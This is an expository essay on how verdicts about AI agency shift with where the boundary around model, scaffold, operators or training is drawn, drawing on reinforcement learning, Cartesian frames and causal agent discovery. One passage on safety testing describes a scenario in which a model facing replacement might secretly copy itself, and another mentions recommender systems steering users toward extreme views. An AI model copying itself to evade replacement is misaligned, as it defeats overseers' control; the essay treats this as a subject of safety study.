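# How Definitions of Agency Depend on Where the System Boundary Is Drawn

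## The parts of an AI system and the lines that can be drawn around them

An agent, in the loose sense common to philosophy, biology and computer science, is something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Several research traditions have tried to make this definition precise, mostly by proposing a test that determines whether a given system is an agent. Anyone applying such a test must first specify which system they mean. This is rarely difficult for animals. It is harder for a product built on a language model, which consists of a large file of numbers, a program that passes text to and from the model, tools on various machines, and people who set the tasks and can halt the work. The system boundary can include or exclude any of these.

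*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) credits a system with "functional agency" if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts its behaviour when that relation changes. None of these conditions specifies where the system ends. The environment is then whatever lies outside the system, so it can't be used to decide where to draw the boundary.

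Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, consider the simplest case, a language model that answers one prompt, with no memory and no tools. An observer sees only one query and one answer, and it is unclear how to distinguish the supposed agent from the model, the user's prompt, or the environment that the text describes. They also argue that agents built on language models struggle to satisfy any criterion of agency. One can reject this much stronger claim and still accept that the agent is hard to identify.

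### One cycle of a language-model agent

The weights are the trained numerical parameters of a model, and ordinary use doesn't change them. With the weights loaded, the model takes in text and produces text. Everything else in an agent product happens through the scaffold, which is the software around the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold builds a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on what the shell may access, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. The model emits some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, appends the request and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends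 the whole text back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model emits a message for the user instead of a tool request, and control returns to the user.

The model keeps nothing between these calls. Any continuity in a session comes from the text that the scaffold stores and resends, and when that text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. Much of the decision-making can also happen in the scaffold. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), a scaffold's usual functions include setting the rules for when to stop, when to retry after a failure, and which tools the model may use.

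Practitioners disagree about what "scaffold", "harness" and "agent" mean. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the loop that runs it, but notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. This distinction matters little for drawing boundaries, so "scaffold" can cover both. The disagreement about "agent" matters more. Hugging Face defines the agent as the model plus everything around it that lets it act. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes the environment in which an agent runs, such as the files and websites it can reach, as one of the agent's four components. Most formal definitions treat the environment as separate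 from the agent, so ordinary usage does not settle where the boundary goes.

### Where the line can go

Three boundaries come up again and again in arguments about whether an AI system is an agent.

The narrowest boundary contains only the weights. The candidate agent then perceives only prompts and can act only by producing text. If a file is deleted, it is the scaffold that deletes it, and the scaffold is part of the environment.

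A wider line encloses the model and its scaffold. The candidate agent then has a memory, perceives files and error messages, and acts through commands that change them. Developers usually test this combined system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

The widest of the three boundaries includes the model, the scaffold and the operators, who are the people or organisations that set the tasks, watch the results and can change the instructions or the parts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding product, Claude Code, gives a factual reason to look at this larger unit. Newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that share passed 40% by their 750th session. Interruptions also rose,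 from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Some of the shift in approvals may come from users changing a default setting that requires them, but either trend could occur without any change to the model's weights. Anthropic concludes that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

A fourth boundary extends back in time to include the training process that produced the weights. In the reinforcement learning that Hugging Face describes, a program called a trainer runs the agent through many tasks, scores the results and updates the weights based on the scores. Within this boundary, the system alters its own weights in response to outcomes, whereas within the other three the weights are usually fixed. Training can also move functions from the scaffold to the weights, because a model that has practised with tools may learn for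 itself when to stop or try again.

### Policy, causal model and conditional independence

The formal definitions rely on a few shared concepts.

A *policy* is the rule by which a system's outputs depend on its inputs. "Heat on below 19 degrees, off otherwise" is the complete policy of a simple thermostat. If chance is involved, the policy gives a probability for each possible output. A policy always belongs to something with a boundary. The policy of the weights maps prompts to text, and the policy of the model plus scaffold maps files and error messages to commands. Similarly, Hugging Face locates an agent's policy partly in the weights and partly in the software around them.

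A *causal model* is a set of variables, with arrows that show which depend directly on which, and a rule for how each variable responds when the ones it depends on change. For example, low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the needle and storms are correlated and either one predicts the other. But pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm, which the correlation alone doesn't show. A causal model shows this by having arrows from pressure to the needle and from pressure to storms, but none between the needle and storms.

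*Conditional independence* holds between two variables when, once a third is known, learning one says nothing further about the other. In this simple picture the barometer serves again. Anyone who already knows the air pressure $A$ gains nothing for a forecast of the storm $S$ by looking at the needle $N$ as well:

$$P(S \mid A, N) = P(S \mid A).$$

The model keeps no state between calls, so anyone who knows its weights and the full current prompt learns nothing more about the next output from the session's earlier history.

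### The server-repair system

The differences between these boundaries show up even in a very small system. Suppose a server has a fault that exactly one of two commands will fix, and each command is equally likely to be the right one. An assistant built on a language model tries one command and, if that fails, gets one retry. Engineers can build this assistant in two ways.

| | Version A | Version B |
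|---|---|---|
| First command | The model chooses it | The model chooses it |
| If it fails | The scaffold puts the error message into a new prompt | The scaffold detects the failure and does not call the model again |
| Second command | The model reads the error and chooses the other command | A fixed rule in the scaffold runs the other command |
| Calls to the model when the first command fails | Two | One |

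Assume that the model makes its first choice in the same way in both versions, and that in version A it always switches after an error. Then, in both versions, half of all faults end after one command and the other half after two, so someone watching only the server could not tell which version was installed. Both designs are ordinary. Version A is a simplified Codex loop, and version B puts the retry rule in the scaffold, where *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* says such rules are commonly found.

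### Why the answer matters

Tests, safety arguments and legal duties all apply to whatever people call the agent. The clearest numbers come from tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 test runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate how well rankings would hold up under new conditions. Its reliability coefficient runs from 0, where the ranking is all noise, to 1. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models.

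The reason lies in a single quantity, the variance $\sigma^2_{MA}$ that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. For someone choosing a finished product this good fit is part of what the test should measure. For someone ranking models it is error, and extra tasks do not remove it. With unlimited tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking climbs only to

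$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MA}/n_a},$$

where $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between the models themselves. If the two variances are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, the ceiling is two thirds. The ceiling for complete systems is 1. Most of the benchmarks for which Hardy and colleagues list the design covered only two scaffolds and the rest three, so the low figures for models partly reflect thin sampling. More scaffolds would raise them.

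The scaffold affects some models much more than others. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long multilingual office tasks, ran the same models in four scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92.3% of tasks on the first attempt in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 stayed between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also claims, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that its model carries over well from one scaffold to another, though the company is reporting on its own product. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results with a larger gap, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, but acknowledges that public scaffolds differ in so many ways at once that nobody can say which component is responsible.

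The scaffold can also change how a model works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". Claude Opus 4.6 took 3% of its answers from looking at a rendered figure when it ran inside Claude Code, but tried this in 31% of runs inside a different scaffold, CORE-Agent.

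The same problem affects safety arguments, because many safety tests describe a situation to a bare model and ask what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers may not carry over to an agent built on the same model. In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells a model that a retrained version will replace it tomorrow and asks, yes or no, whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working at a company would instead receive lunch plans, policy documents and emails, one of which mentions a coming upgrade. It would have to notice this and infer what it means, and it would have tools to act with. They call their case preliminary and the question an open empirical one. But someone who has shown that the weights give safe answers still has to argue that the model plus scaffold will behave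 safely.

Where the line is drawn determines who is legally responsible for the system. One firm may train the weights, a second may write the scaffold, and a third may run the product with its own staff. A rule that bound "the provider of an agent" would apply to different firms depending on whether it counted the weights, the scaffold, or the product as the agent.

Six views compete over how boundary and agency are related:

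- Agency is relative to a frame, a set of prior choices about boundary, variables and goals, and a system is an agent only given such choices.
- A causal experiment can identify the agent: change how actions lead to outcomes, and see what adapts its policy in response.
- A Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside statistically independent of the outside once they are known, marks the agent's edge.
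- Agency is a gain in prediction, so that a system is an agent to the degree that assuming a goal helps an observer forecast its behaviour.
- One boundary is privileged, for instance the one between the learned core and the engineered control around it.
- Several overlapping agents can be equally real, so that the weights, the product and the organisation running it may all qualify at once.

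## The view that agency is relative to a chosen frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, to argue that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They also claim that the system itself does not determine which frame to use.

Reinforcement learning is a natural starting point for this view, because its definition of an agent can be very permissive. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent is any function

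$$\lambda : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}),$$

which takes a history of past actions and observations (from the set $\mathcal{H}$) and returns a probability for each action in $\mathcal{A}$. This is just a policy, so a program that presses the same button forever qualifies. An environment is a function of the same kind that returns observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) draws out a consequence: swap the labels "action" and "observation", and every agent becomes an environment and every environment an agent. A thermostat acts on a room by switching the heating, but the room could equally be the agent, with temperatures as its actions. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either description. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the field has concentrated on modelling environments rather than agents, which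 may help explain why so thin a definition has been enough.

### Four conditions and the choices behind them

Asking whether a thermostat is an agent requires a richer definition. Abel and colleagues adapt theirs from *Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. Their definition requires an agent to meet four conditions. It must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings (individuality), originate its own actions (source of action), have goals or norms that regulate what it does (normativity), and steer its experience in light of those goals (adaptivity). For each condition, Abel and colleagues look for a choice an observer must make before checking whether a system meets it.

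With individuality, the decision is where to put the boundary. The paper's example, taken from the physicist Niels Bohr, is a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of how the person acts and observes. According to the paper, Harutyunyan, one of its authors, holds in her 2020 essay *What Is an Agent?* that the boundary could plausibly include the stick or leave it out. The boundary of a program that learns through a neural network could likewise include every layer of the network and the random number generator, or only the last few layers.

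The second condition excludes things that only move because their surroundings push them. A wall hit by a wrecking ball is excluded because the energy that knocks it down comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird's wingbeat starts inside the bird. Kenton and colleagues developed a test that can make this distinction precise using a causal model, but they acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes.

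They think normativity is the most important condition, but anything with outputs can pass for goal-directed. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be described as having that goal. A rock could be described as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Behaviour alone does not rule these descriptions out, so the observer needs another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

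For adaptivity, they cite Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that the useful question is what it adapts to. They also cite a theorem from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, which they take to show that whether any policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one regards as meaningful. In Version A of the server-repair system, for example, the model chooses the other command after an error message. The weights adapt if any change of output in response to a new input counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts, because the rule "switch after an error" was there from the start.

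On this account, a system is an agent if and only if it meets all four conditions. If it meets three of them in two frames but meets the fourth in only one of those frames, it is an agent only in that frame.

### What moves with the boundary in reinforcement learning

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives the most precise support for the claim about boundaries. Jiang starts with programs that learn to play video games, which often shrink the high-resolution screen image before passing it to the neural network. The same code can be described with the shrinking as part of the agent, which then receives full-resolution screens, or as part of the environment, which then supplies smaller ones.

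A simplified version of a construction in Jiang's appendix shows what does change. The game lasts one step and has two equally likely screens, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Pressing left gives a reward of 1 on $s_1$ and 0 on $s_2$, and pressing right does the reverse. A preprocessing step turns both screens into the same feature $x$, so the part of the program that chooses a button cannot distinguish them.

Suppose first that preprocessing belongs to the agent. The environment then supplies screens, and the optimal value $Q^*$ of each action, meaning the expected reward for taking it and acting as well as possible afterwards, is

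$$Q^*(s_1,\text{left}) = Q^*(s_2,\text{right}) = 1, \qquad Q^*(s_1,\text{right}) = Q^*(s_2,\text{left}) = 0.$$

The best policy presses left on the first screen and right on the second, and its average reward is

$$v^* = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1.$$

Now put preprocessing in the environment. The environment supplies only $x$, and each button pays off half the time:

$$Q^*(x,\text{left}) = Q^*(x,\text{right}) = \tfrac12, \qquad v^* = \tfrac12.$$

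The program's expected score is the same under both descriptions. If it presses left with probability $p$, it gets $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12$, whatever $p$ is. It therefore falls half a point short of the optimum when preprocessing is inside the boundary, but is optimal when preprocessing is outside.

The choice of boundary also doesn't affect learning. Suppose the program stores the button and the reward from each round and fits its predictions to them by least squares. Its predictions can depend only on $x$, so every number in the calculation is the same under both boundaries, and with enough data it predicts about 0.5 for either button. Jiang shows that this holds for many existing algorithms once the engineer has fixed what the learned functions can represent. Monte Carlo tree search is an exception. It plans by returning to the current state many times and trying different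 continuations. Returning to "the same state" could mean copying the computer's whole memory, including the random number generator, or replaying the same actions and observations, and these give different results.

The mathematical guarantees about algorithms depend much more on the boundary. In a simpler example, with two situations and only one available action, Jiang applies a standard performance bound to the same problem under two boundaries. The bound guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under one and −0.5 under the other, even though no reward is below 0 and an agent with only one action can't choose badly. He then proves guarantees that don't depend on the boundary, though he does not want theorists to abandon the older kind, which is easier to work with.

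One quantity on Jiang's list, the best achievable reward, bears directly on agency. It depends on where the boundary is drawn, whereas the average reward of a fixed policy from the normal starting conditions does not, because anyone can estimate that average by running the program and taking the mean. A test that scored goal pursuit by how close a system comes to the best achievable reward would therefore give this program half marks or full marks depending on the boundary, even though the boundary has no effect on what the program does. Jiang makes no claim about whether the program is an agent, and his result bears on that question only through tests of this sort.

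### Many splits of one world

Jiang moves one component across the line. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, offers a general way to write down different splits of the same world and compare them. A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds is a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$. $A$ is the set of ways the agent can be, $E$ is the set of ways the environment can be, and the dot is a function

$$\cdot : A \times E \to W$$

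that gives the world resulting from each combination. His first example has a person who either carries an umbrella or doesn't, without knowing the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the environment's, and the cells are the four possible worlds. An agent *controls* a property of the world if one of its options guarantees the property and another rules it out, whatever the environment does. The person controls whether there is an umbrella but not whether it rains. An agent *observes* a property if it can make any choice depend on that property, meaning that for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first where the property holds and the second where it fails. The person can't do this with rain, because the table has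 no row for "umbrella only if it rains".

Transposing the table makes the weather the agent. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also splits the same four worlds in two other ways, one with a powerless bystander as the agent and one with the person and the weather combined into a single agent.

| Agent | Its options | The umbrella | The rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 2 | controls | neither |
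| The weather | 2 | neither | controls |
| A bystander | 1 | observes | observes |
| Person and weather together | 4 | controls | controls |

The bystander observes everything only trivially, because it has a single option and every conditional choice amounts to taking it. Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same property, provided the environment has at least one possible state. Whether the agent observes rain, controls it or does neither therefore depends on the split between agent and environment, even though the four worlds stay the same.

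The choice of worlds matters as well as the split. Suppose someone keeps the person as the agent but records only whether the person ends up wet or dry. The umbrella row becomes "dry, dry" and the other row "wet, dry". The person can still guarantee staying dry but cannot guarantee getting wet, since the sun may shine. By the definition above, the person now controls nothing, even though the only change is a coarser description.

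*Boundaries vs Frames* uses "boundary" for a division of objects into inside and outside, and "frame" for a division of the possible states into two independent factors. Every boundary gives a frame, but some frames don't correspond to any boundary. For example, an engineer could treat the decision to retry as the agent's choice in a product that implements that decision partly in the weights and partly in the scaffold.

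But the formalism supports only part of the relativist case. It allows many splits of one world but doesn't determine whether there is an agent under any of them. A Cartesian frame contains a split and a set of worlds, whereas Abel and colleagues' frames also contain standards for goals and adaptation. A Cartesian frame also assumes that whatever occupies the rows can choose freely, and it omits utilities. Few people would conclude from the second line of the table that the weather is an agent.

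### Relative, arbitrary and subjective

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They offer no rigorous definition of a reference frame and no formal proof, and name both as next steps. These gaps matter because their premises are weaker than their conclusion. On causal variables, they claim only that in some cases one plausible choice reveals an agent and another doesn't. Their claim about adaptivity covers "many" systems, and their claim about goals covers "nearly all". These premises could all be true even if some systems counted as agents in every plausible frame. Perhaps observers always need a frame, but different frames only sometimes give them different answers. Finding out how often would require a rigorous definition that specifies which frames are admissible.

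They also move too quickly from "chosen" to "arbitrary". A verdict is *relative* if it needs a frame as well as a system, so that the complete statement is "$S$ is an agent in frame $F$". It is *arbitrary* if no reason favours one frame over another, and *subjective* if it depends on what an observer thinks or feels. Their examples support the claim that verdicts about agency are relative. Yet they describe the commitments that make up a frame as arbitrary, and repeat the word in their claim about goals.

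People often have good reasons for choosing one frame over another. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) accepts that it can be unclear which lines of a program are the agent and which are the environment, and that there is no sharp boundary between a person and the world. It argues that we draw boundaries around parts that are relatively connected and stable because this helps us describe what is going on. In the two-screen game, an engineer who can rewrite the preprocessing should care about the optimum of 1, while one who must leave it unchanged should care about 0.5.

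Some frames are bad for a given purpose. Jiang notes that moving all the random draws into the environment's starting state makes any random process deterministic. The "optimal" agent under that boundary acts as if it knew every future coin toss. In his appendix, he imagines training a program to copy a similarly well-informed expert on a long task. The task ends with a choice like the one in the two-screen game, except that the expert can tell the screens apart. The expert always collects the final reward, so it has no reason to act sensibly earlier in the task, and a program that cannot tell the screens apart gains nothing useful from copying it.

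"Arbitrary" might mean only that the system does not determine the choice of frame. That weaker claim is easier to defend, but it is the same as the claim that agency is relative to a frame.

A more serious objection is that moving the boundary changes which system is being described. A car weighs more with its driver than without, but this doesn't make weight relative to a frame in any deep sense, because the car alone and the car with its driver are different things. Similarly, if a language model's weights are an agent and the product built on them isn't, or the reverse, these could be ordinary facts about two systems. Jiang's numbers fit this reading well. The most that any replacement for the preprocessing and the button-chooser together could earn is 1, and the most that any replacement for the button-chooser alone could earn is 0.5.

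Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection. They grant that individuality may differ in kind from the other conditions, since it involves selecting which system is under discussion, and that it is natural to conclude that a new boundary gives a new agent. They reply that their argument does not rest on individuality alone. Even when the boundary around a thermostat is fixed, one still has to decide what counts as a meaningful goal and as adaptation.

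The reply succeeds, but it weakens the argument considerably by resting it on three conditions with less formal mathematical support than the boundary has. For two of them, the apparent frame-dependence could be only a difference in wording. Someone who counts any change of output as adaptation and someone who counts only a change of rule may mean different things by "adaptive". Once each says what they mean, they can agree on every fact about the thermostat. Abel and colleagues expect frame-dependence to survive however people settle the meaning of "agent", but they don't argue for this in detail. Source of action is probably the best case for relativity that goes beyond wording, because the answer can change with the variables in the model even when the definition and the system stay fixed.

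Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object, in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. They look instead for a necessary condition for agency in how a system processes information internally.

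A relativist can answer that velocity depends on a frame too. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second, in a train passing a platform at 30, is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the platform. Both figures are objective, since anyone can measure them and nobody's opinion affects the result. Similarly, it can be a fact that a thermostat is an agent in one frame and not in another. This answers Kagan and colleagues' objection as they state it, since a property can be relative without being subjective. Their own approach does not entirely avoid the problem either. They acknowledge that the border between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system runs inside another, so an observer has to say which system's internal processing to examine.

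Still, the theory of agency is less developed than the comparison with velocity suggests. Physicists have a rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another (here, add 30), and they know which quantities stay the same in all frames. That is a large part of why relative velocities cause no confusion. For agency, only parts of such a theory exist. Jiang identifies one quantity that stays the same when the boundary changes and several that don't, and Garrabrant defines mappings between Cartesian frames that show when one agent is at least as strong as another. Nobody has yet turned these results into a rule for converting a verdict on agency from one frame to another.

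Until such a rule exists, a great deal depends on how people choose their frames, and Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing them are defensible. The one candidate they describe comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. Applied to frames, this could mean preferring the one with the most predictive or explanatory power.

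The two-screen game shows how this principle might work. If we assume that the program does as well as it can, we predict an average reward of 1 with preprocessing inside the boundary and 0.5 with it outside. The program earns 0.5, so the principle favours the narrower boundary. But an engineer who wants to improve the program would do better with the wider one, because the preprocessing is holding the program back. The right frame may also change over time. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the division between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings. A principle for choosing frames would need rules for whether prediction or repair comes first and how often to choose again.

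## The view that a causal experiment identifies the agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition settles what counts as a goal and what counts as adaptation, both of which the relativist leaves to the observer. Anyone who accepts it can, in principle, find the agents in a system by experiment.

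The definition excludes things that produce a good outcome by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if its customers cared more about cost, provided it knew about the change. Kenton and colleagues take this sensitivity to consequences as the mark of a system that acts for reasons.

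### The mouse and the cheese

Their smallest example has a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right ($D$), but there is ice on the floor, so its final position ($X$) matches its decision only with probability $p = 0.75$. Otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$, and the mouse gets a utility ($U$) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right therefore succeeds with probability

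$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

and going left with probability 0.30.

$D$, $X$ and $U$ are *object-level variables*, which record what happens in a single run. Each has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, that determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. $\tilde{X}$ is how slippery the ice is, $\tilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy.

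An experimenter can intervene at either level. Giving the mouse cheese in one run, wherever the mouse ends up, changes $U$ but gives the mouse no chance to adapt. Moving the cheese to the left in every run changes $\tilde{U}$, and a mouse that learns from previous runs will start going left. To measure the policy, the experimenter waits until the mouse has stopped learning and then watches many runs. The following table shows what an ideally adaptive mouse would do under several settings.

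| Ice ($p$) | Cheese ($q$) | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

A little algebra explains the pattern. The advantage of going right over going left is

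$$(2p-1)(2q-1),$$

which changes sign when either $p$ or $q$ crosses one half. The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, so the causal model needs an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ and another from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$.

### Finding decisions and goals

These arrows don't yet distinguish what the mouse wants from what merely helps it get there. The mouse adapts to the ice only because the ice affects its chances of finding cheese. To separate the two, Kenton and colleagues use interventions that make a variable ignore its causes. Formally, such an intervention sets the mechanism $\tilde{V}$ of a variable $V$ to a value $\tilde{v}$ for which

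$$\Pr(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}^V, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{V}=\tilde{v})) = \Pr(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{V}=\tilde{v})),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}^V$ stands for the object-level variables that directly affect $V$, and "do" marks something the experimenter imposes. An arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ is *terminal* if it passes two tests:

1. $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the experimenter has cut $W$ off from everything it directly affects.
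2. $\tilde{V}$ stops responding to $\tilde{W}$ once the experimenter has cut $V$ off from everything it directly affects.

The ice fails the first test. Setting $q$ to one half makes the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, so the mouse's position no longer matters. The formula then gives zero for every value of $p$, and the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice. The cheese passes both tests. In the first test, there is nothing to cut because nothing lies downstream of $U$, so the mouse responds to $q$ as before. In the second, setting $p$ to one half makes the mouse's position independent of its decision, and the formula gives zero for every value of $q$.

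The full procedure has two algorithms. In the first, the experimenter takes each ordered pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. The experimenter then tests which arrows between mechanisms are terminal. The second algorithm identifies the agents from the resulting graph. A terminal arrow points from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision, and decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect their mechanisms. For the mouse, the procedure identifies $D$ as a decision, $U$ as its utility and $X$ as an ordinary chance event.

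Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, including after any intervention on a mechanism. This implies that it finds out about the intervention.
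- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch policy without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows point to.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Without the rule about ties, for example, a mouse might switch direction at random when $p$ is one half, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it was responding to the cheese.

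These assumptions are demanding, and no real mouse or language model maximises expected utility in every situation. The theorem also starts from a system whose decisions and utilities are already labelled, and shows that the experiment recovers those labels. It therefore supports the method for finding ideal players of a game, but does not prove that everything that adapts this way should be called an agent. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds any decision whose goal, or some step on the way to it, is among the variables, but it may also flag things that aren't decisions.

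The experiment also requires many tests. The mouse example has only six variables, but these make 30 ordered pairs, and the experimenter has to test each pair under every setting of the other four variables. The number of settings grows exponentially as variables are added, although search methods that make further assumptions take less work. In the discussion under *Discovering Agents*, the LessWrong post announcing the paper, one author conceded that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. The author thought the experiment was valuable mainly because it could be run in principle, which makes informal arguments about agency more precise.

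### Systems that adapt through their makers

A thermostat is a simple test of the definition. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

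They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, changing what its actions do generally doesn't change the policy, although training in the changed environment would have produced a different one. So the training process counts as an agent, but the trained policy generally does not. Of the boundaries people draw around AI systems, the one that includes training is therefore the most likely to contain an agent by this test.

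They regard this as an insight rather than an inconvenience, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This view has some merit, since we can't explain why a thermostat switches on below 19 degrees without mentioning someone who wanted a warm room.

But including a thing's makers in the system makes agents very easy to find. A carpenter who cuts a wedge to hold a door open would have cut a thicker one for a wider gap, so the wedge and carpenter together pass the test, even though only the carpenter adapts. If something passes only when we include its makers, we learn little about how it will behave once they have gone. This matters for safety because a frozen policy could be very good at pursuing the goal it was trained on and still fail to detect when its actions start to have different effects.

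The LessWrong post's author accepted some of this in the comments. When a commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, the author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The author added that some systems might be "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite. The author described these thoughts as half-developed.

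Including the creation process can also change a safety analysis. Content recommendation systems may push users towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. An earlier proposal was meant to remove any incentive to change users' opinions by training the system on clicks predicted from a model of their original opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, which changes what the system recommends. The system's policy therefore responds to how its recommendations influence people. The original diagram didn't show this, because it left out how the user model was made.

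### One agent or two

The number of agents can depend on the level of detail. An *actor-critic* learner, a common design in reinforcement learning, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version that acts once. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate is to the actual reward.

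Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action 0 leads to the second state with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.7. The first state pays a reward with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9. An accurate critic then reports

$$Q(0) = 0.2 \cdot 0.9 + 0.8 \cdot 0.1 = 0.26, \qquad Q(1) = 0.7 \cdot 0.9 + 0.3 \cdot 0.1 = 0.66,$$

and the actor chooses action 1. Now let the experimenter swap the effects of the two actions. If the critic's report stays fixed, the actor still chooses action 1, because nothing it cares about has changed. If the critic can respond, it swaps its two estimates and the actor switches to action 0. An experimenter who includes the critic among the variables, and holds it fixed when testing the actor, will therefore find two agents with different goals. One who records only actions, states and rewards will find a single agent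 that pursues reward.

The difference affects what we conclude about incentives. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one seemingly reasonable diagram, with the critic as the only agent, implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. In practice the system plainly is trying to influence them, as the single-agent model correctly implies. Kenton and colleagues call that model an accurate but less detailed description of the same system.

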